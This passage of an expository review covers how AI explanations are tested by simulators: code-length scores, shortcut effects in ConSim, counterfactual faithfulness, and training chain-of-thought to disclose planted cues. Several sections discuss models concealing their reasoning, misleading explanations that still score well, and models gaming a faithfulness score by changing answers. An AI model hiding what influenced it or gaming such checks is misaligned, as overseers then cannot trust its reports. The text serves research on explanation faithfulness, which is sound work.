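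The average message is about as long as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student. If the teacher gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.53 bits, while encoding an actual decision with the student's forecast takes 1 bit. Once the two networks' probabilities agree, further examples take almost no bits, however random the teacher's decisions are. Each message also has a small overhead, which is negligible when the message covers a large batch of examples.

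Qiu and colleagues report that, for networks trained on text and images, these codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than full prequential codes, which include the data. Researchers often subtract the finished network's loss on the data to isolate the part that describes the network, as Voita and Titov did. Qiu and colleagues object that the result isn't the length of any message from which a receiver could rebuild the network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* adds that both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest descriptions, so their difference is not a limit on anything. In its experiments, the subtracted prequential estimate was typically several times the new code's length, but the two correlated well. It recommends the prequential estimate for rough rankings, since the new method usually takes two to ten times as long.

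In tests of explanations, this criticism applies to how the total is split between learning and final performance, but not to the total itself. The 7 bits that B saves are the difference in length between two working codes for the lender's 200 decisions. Any randomness in the decisions adds the same expected number of bits to both codes, so it doesn't change the expected difference. The −3 bits for learning are useful for comparing explanations, but they don't measure how much information the simulator's weights contain.

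### Choosing a score

A tester who calculates a prequential code already has most of what a held-out test would provide, because the block losses show how well the simulator predicts new decisions at each stage of learning. The extra computing can also be modest. Perez and colleagues used nine blocks for 10,000 examples, so the eight training sets contain 11,285 examples in total, slightly more than one full training set. Tuning each run separately requires more computing.

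The most useful result to publish is the loss for each block, with and without explanations, because readers can then calculate the saving for the number of decisions they expect to see. A tester who also has separate test decisions can report the finished simulator's gain on those decisions beside the total saving.

| | Held-out information | Prequential code length |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Good forecasts after a chosen amount of training | Good forecasts throughout, including quick learning |
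| How it overfits | The tester tries many explanations or settings on the same test set, or the test cases repeat training cases | The tester chooses the explanation, block sizes, order or learner that gives the shortest code |
| How it underfits | A simulator with too little training misses a useful explanation | Early mistakes outweigh later gains, or the last retraining comes too early |
| Data needed | Separate training, development and test decisions | One sequence of decisions, with part of each training set reserved for tuning |
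| Computing needed | One training run with explanations and one without | Several runs of increasing size for each, repeated over several orders |
| When to report the other score too | Users will have few past decisions to learn from | Users will see many more decisions than the test contains, or the block losses with and without explanations cross |

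## What a high score does not show

Accuracy, usable information and code length all depend on a simulator's predictions, and a simulator can predict well without using the explanation. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models as simulators to rank explanation methods on a large scale. Some of the same researchers later found two ways these simulators could score well while learning almost nothing about the task model.

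### Simulators that do not need the explanation

ConSim tests explanations made of *concepts*. A program finds patterns in a text classifier's internal activity, labels each with the words that activate it most strongly, and estimates how much the pattern counts towards each class. For a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies, one concept might be labelled "D.D.S., dentistry, teeth" and count towards "dentist".

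The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the main concepts for each class. It may then study 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without any explanations. The classifier misclassified half of the 40 texts. Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers ranked the methods within each experimental setting and counted how often each method beat each of the others. Three methods came out ahead, and two did worse than no explanation.

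Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the test with small open models as simulators. The methods ranked in roughly the same order. But a simulator given only the task description and class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, still predicted over 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs on several datasets.

Knowing the correct answers can't account for this, because it would give a score of only 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, a simulator has to reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. This probably happens because some texts mislead both of them, just as an applicant's very new account might lead both a broker and a lender's model to underrate the applicant. Testing on more of the task model's errors therefore removes the advantage of knowing the right answer, but a simulator can still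 gain by making the same mistakes.

With the main simulator, adding concepts or highlighted words as explanations gave statistically significant gains, but these were small compared with the variation between settings. Two other simulators gave similar results, and a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern. The quality of the concepts also made little difference. Two methods had the same average score, 0.712, although for biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one described dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against "dentist".

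Poché and colleagues propose the *shortcut hypothesis* that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, and explanations change their predictions only slightly. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label nearly every time, regardless of what else they were shown, so they must have missed almost all of the classifier's errors. Explanations helped most when the labels were emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling the simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

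They concede that this evidence does not prove the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have added little useful information. A tester could check by building a classifier with an odd rule, such as labelling everyone who mentions a university a dentist, and giving the simulator that rule as the explanation. If the simulator then predicted the odd outputs, small gains elsewhere would more likely be due to weak explanations than to the simulator ignoring them.

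### Hiding the names of the classes

In 2025, Poché and colleagues tried to keep the simulator from solving the task itself by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that sees no examples or explanations should then do no better than chance. But a simulator can learn from an explanation which class each label stands for, and can then solve the task itself.

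The 2026 study showed this with a baseline whose only concepts were the names of the classes. The baseline linked Class_0 to "surgeon" but gave the simulator no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. With the class names hidden, this baseline beat every other concept method. The study did not compare the baseline with highlighted words or written reasons under the same conditions.

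Suppose the lender in the loan office reports each decision as "Outcome 1" or "Outcome 2", and a letter states that Outcome 1 is for applicants who seem too risky. The broker doesn't learn from this how the lender judges risk, but can now use their own knowledge of credit to predict decisions, and may do well. Withholding the letters during the test doesn't help, because Outcome 1 means the same thing for every later applicant. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough either, since "D.D.S." identifies dentists just as clearly.

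This also casts doubt on the rankings. Most of the visible differences between concept methods appeared when the class names were hidden, so a method may have ranked highly because its words identified the classes rather than because they described what the classifier responds to.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

- Include more of the task model's errors.
- Add a baseline that only reveals the labels.
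- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times to give stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulators can't already solve.

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. A stronger simulator might follow an explanation better, but it would also have more knowledge of the task, so the last recommendation seems the most important. The medical and business records used by Mayne and colleagues partly meet it. Even when the task models' stated confidence was high, only 57 per cent of their answers were right, so a simulator could not have predicted them well from the correct answers alone.

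### A false reason that predicts well

A simulator can also make full use of an explanation that is false. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with two or more late payments and approves everyone else, but its letters give a different reason, that debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Among 200 applicants in the lender's home town, debts and late payments nearly always go together:

| | Debts above 40 per cent | Debts at or below 40 per cent |
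|---|---|---|
| Refused for late payments | 57 | 3 |
| Approved | 3 | 137 |

A broker who believes the letters predicts 194 of the 200 decisions correctly, or 97 per cent. Always guessing "approved" would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the letters seem to add 27 percentage points.

The lender then opens a branch in a commuter town, where many people have large mortgages and pay them on time. The model again refuses 60 of 200 applicants, but only 20 of those 60 have high debts, and so do 60 of the 140 it approves. The same broker now predicts 20 refusals and 80 approvals correctly, an accuracy of 50 per cent. With the same model and the same letters, the letters now lower the broker's accuracy by 20 points instead of raising it by 27.

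A counterfactual test could have exposed the false reason before the move, but only with the right changes. Take a refused applicant from the home town with debts at 50 per cent of income and three late payments:

| Change to the application | The broker predicts | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| A different postcode | Refused | Refused |
| Debts cut to 20 per cent and late payments to zero | Approved | Approved |
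| Debts cut to 20 per cent | Approved | Refused |
| Late payments cut to zero | Refused | Approved |

Only the last two changes separate the stated reason from the real one. They produce applicants who are rare in the home town, where just 6 of the 200 have one problem without the other. A tester who picks changed applications at random from the town's records will rarely include such a case.

Tests based on realistic data can leave out the cases needed to tell rival explanations apart. For example, Mayne and colleagues reject as unrealistic an edit that produces an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month, a combination that does not occur in their staff records. A tester needs that case to find out whether a model responds to an employee's rank or pay. Impossible combinations should be left out, but some unrealistic combinations are only rare. A tester can first list the plausible rival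 reasons, then choose cases where they predict different choices and report the score on those cases separately.

Even the best choice of edits shows only which inputs affect the decision. One program might count late payments, while another might look up each application in an enormous table that gives the same answers. Because the two agree on every application, a researcher can't distinguish them by editing applications and would have to look inside them.

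### Is prediction enough for faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues nevertheless define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They point out that the true reasons for a model's answer are not available for comparison, and that established methods such as LIME already explain a model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour around a particular case. People also use explanations to work out how a model will treat similar cases.

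The best evidence for the explanations is that they can reflect differences between models that gave the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude mentioned low salary, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five simulators predicted a model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's, a result that a generic explanation of why people leave jobs could not have produced.

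This example was hand-picked, and on average a model's own explanations had only a small advantage over those of outside models. But the advantage also appeared when the researchers turned off the reasoning that GPT-5.2 and Claude write before answering, so the explanations did not just summarise that reasoning. In tests of one model, the normalised gain fell as the second record differed from the first in more ways, as one would expect if an explanation describes how the model treats cases like the one it explains.

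Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models hide their use of sensitive features. In the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make an explanation more likely to mislead all five simulators. In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead all five when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues take this pattern to mean that models have trouble describing complicated reasoning, not that they conceal prejudice. But a model that made little use of race would give the same result for race, whether or not its explanations would disclose that use.

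The lender's move to the commuter town raises a strong objection to the definition. By the predictive standard, the debt explanation is faithful in the first town and unfaithful in the second, even though the same process produced the decisions in both. A defender could reply that the standard should cover every relevant input. That would rule out the debt explanation, but no test covers every relevant input, so a high score would then be only evidence of faithfulness.

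Part of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict too many changes in the model's answers. Attaching the sentence "this model usually gives similar cases the same answer" to every case might have produced some of the same gain, although that sentence gives no reason for any decision. Using it as a control would show how much of the gain comes from the content of the individual explanations.

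The gains were also much smaller when Mayne and colleagues used questions about social stereotypes, with counterfactuals written by another language model. Explanations by Qwen3-32B removed 9.4 per cent of the simulators' errors and those by Gemma 3 27B removed 2.9 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for each model in the main test.

An explanation meant to mislead could also score well. The main test gave the models no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to models that try to disguise their reasoning. A lender who wanted to hide a rule based on postcodes could look for the respectable reason that best matched the rule in the local data, and the letters would score higher the better the match.

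So a predictive gain is good evidence about which inputs matter only if the tester has included cases on which the rival reasons disagree.

### Training explanations to help a simulator

Developers can use the score as a training target as well as a test. In *Learning to Scaffold*, which builds on the student–teacher test of Pruthi and colleagues, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) adjusted the explanations so that a student network trained with them would predict the teacher's outputs more accurately once the explanations were withheld. These students simulated the teacher better than students given explanations from earlier methods, on both text and image tasks.

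The learned explanations were also closer to the ones people would give. This suggests that they are plausible, but doesn't show that they are faithful. The training also tailors the explanations to help a particular kind of student model learn, and these explanations may not help a person.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. A simulator reads the reasoning and predicts the model's answer to a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

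One kind of change removed a planted cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Good reasoning should mention the cue's influence when the model would have answered differently without it, and should not claim that influence otherwise. The training doesn't try to stop the model from deferring to professors, only to make its reasoning show when it has done so. Hase and Potts scored the simulator by combining two rates:

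G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

If the simulator correctly identifies 80 per cent of the influenced answers and 90 per cent of the uninfluenced ones, the score is √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85 per cent. A model that always said the cue influenced it would score zero, because the simulator would identify none of the uninfluenced answers.

Training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The improvement did not carry over from cues in favor of an answer to cues against one.

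The other kind of change produced ordinary related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts selected questions on which the simulator and the task model disagreed about the correct answer, so a simulator could not do well just by answering the question itself, the shortcut that Poché and colleagues describe. On these questions, training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points.

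The contrast suggests that the model mostly learned to report a familiar type of influence, not to explain its answers in general. A model trained on the score may also become easier to predict by changing its answers rather than its explanations. A lender could likewise make its decisions easier to predict by replacing a complicated model with a crude one. To keep the model's answers from changing, Hase and Potts included some of its existing answers to the changed questions in the training data.

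### Explanations of surprising behaviour

Planted cues and exam questions are narrow tests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studies explanations of unexpected behaviour in replies to prompts from real conversations. It treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check, not as an account of the model's internal calculations.

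Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and has a strong language model look for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B described code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`. The original names had apparently caused the mistake by suggesting an ordinary range.

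These experiments provide questions for a simulation test, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the answer. The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. The edits with no effect were also plausible, because the agent had chosen to try them.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. Five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of the edits, with and without the explanations. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model.

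The researchers next trained both models to explain themselves by imitating the agent's written reports, which list causes and the experiments that support them. Unlike Hase and Potts, they did not train on the simulation score. The trained explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations were specific and confidently worded, but the causes they gave were often wrong.

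The same explanations can help one reader and hurt another. Suppose following the lender's letters gives the right prediction for 65 applicants in 100. A novice broker who would otherwise get 55 right gains 10 points by following them, while an expert who would otherwise get 80 right loses 15. The expert would do better to follow the letters only when they are right, but may not be able to tell when they are.

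A separate test with planted cues shows what each model learned from training. The researchers asked each trained model why it had given an answer and recorded how often it named the cue as the reason.

| Trained model | Type of cue | Cue had changed the answer | Cue had made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | The user's opinion | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | A hint in an exam question | 59% | 58% |
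| Qwen3.5-397B | The user's opinion | 61% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | A hint in an exam question | 70% | 29% |

Before training, the smaller model hardly ever mentioned cues. It learned to mention them, but not to tell when they mattered. The larger model learned to tell when they mattered to some extent, and its overall accuracy rose from 59 to 68 per cent.

Both models did much better when trained to answer yes-or-no questions about particular edits. On new investigations, they predicted the effects about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts. The experiments therefore contained patterns that the models could learn but that the written explanations did not reliably convey. A different model trained on the same data predicted the target model just as well as the target predicted itself. This does not support Mayne and colleagues' idea that models have privileged knowledge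 of their own behaviour.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues scored predictions by the chance that a true claim about an edit received a higher probability than a false one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools. One tool describes the model's activity in words. Its descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

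### Why the results differ

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. Both studies used Qwen3-8B as a task model, and its explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 8 points in one study but not at all in the other. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain the difference, although the studies used Qwen3-8B differently.

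| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to explain | A two-way decision, usually about a short record | Unexpected behaviour in an open-ended reply |
| What the simulator sees without the explanation | The original question and answer | The full transcript |
| Changed input | Usually another real record | An edit that an investigator thought might matter |
| Reasoning before Qwen3-8B answers | On | Off |

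The task could matter in two ways. A patient's record has about a dozen labelled features, so a model can give a useful explanation by naming the ones it weighed most. An open-ended prompt has far more features that might matter, including the wording of a single phrase. The second study also selected behaviour that had surprised an observer, which probably favours cases where the cause is hard to see. If Gemma had identified the names `max` and `min` as misleading, it might not have made the mistake.

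The strength of the simulators is a less likely reason, since the untrained explanations did not help the weak simulators either. The full transcript may have mattered more, because it could already contain any useful information in the explanation. Mayne and colleagues found small gains on questions about stereotypes, which suggests that explanations can be less useful outside tables of records even when nobody has selected surprising answers. However, those questions also differ from the medical and business records in subject.

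An experimenter could separate these possibilities by testing one task model, with the same reasoning setting throughout, on four kinds of case: ordinary and surprising decisions about records, and ordinary and surprising behaviour in open-ended replies. CHIVE works with prompts from any source, so the experimenter could use it to find surprising decisions in the medical records, and could skip its screening step to get ordinary behaviour from the conversations. The same investigator would choose the edits in all four groups, and the same simulators would predict their effects.

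| Where explanations help | Most likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cases of both kinds, but not surprising ones | The second study selected behaviour that is hard to explain |
| Records of both kinds, but not open-ended replies | Open-ended prompts have too many possible causes |
| Ordinary decisions about records only | Both |
| All four groups | The baseline, the choice of edits or the reasoning setting |
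| None of the four groups | The choice of edits or the reasoning setting |

In the open-ended groups, the experimenter should run the baseline twice, once with the full transcript and once with only the prompt and a short description of the behaviour. If the explanations improve predictions only in the second case, the transcript already contained the useful information in them. Comparing them with an outside model's explanations of the same behaviour would show whether any gain depends on the task model explaining itself.

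If explanations change a quarter of a simulator's predictions, 1,000 cases in each group would be enough for the experiment. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an 8-point gain in any group and distinguish it from no gain in another.
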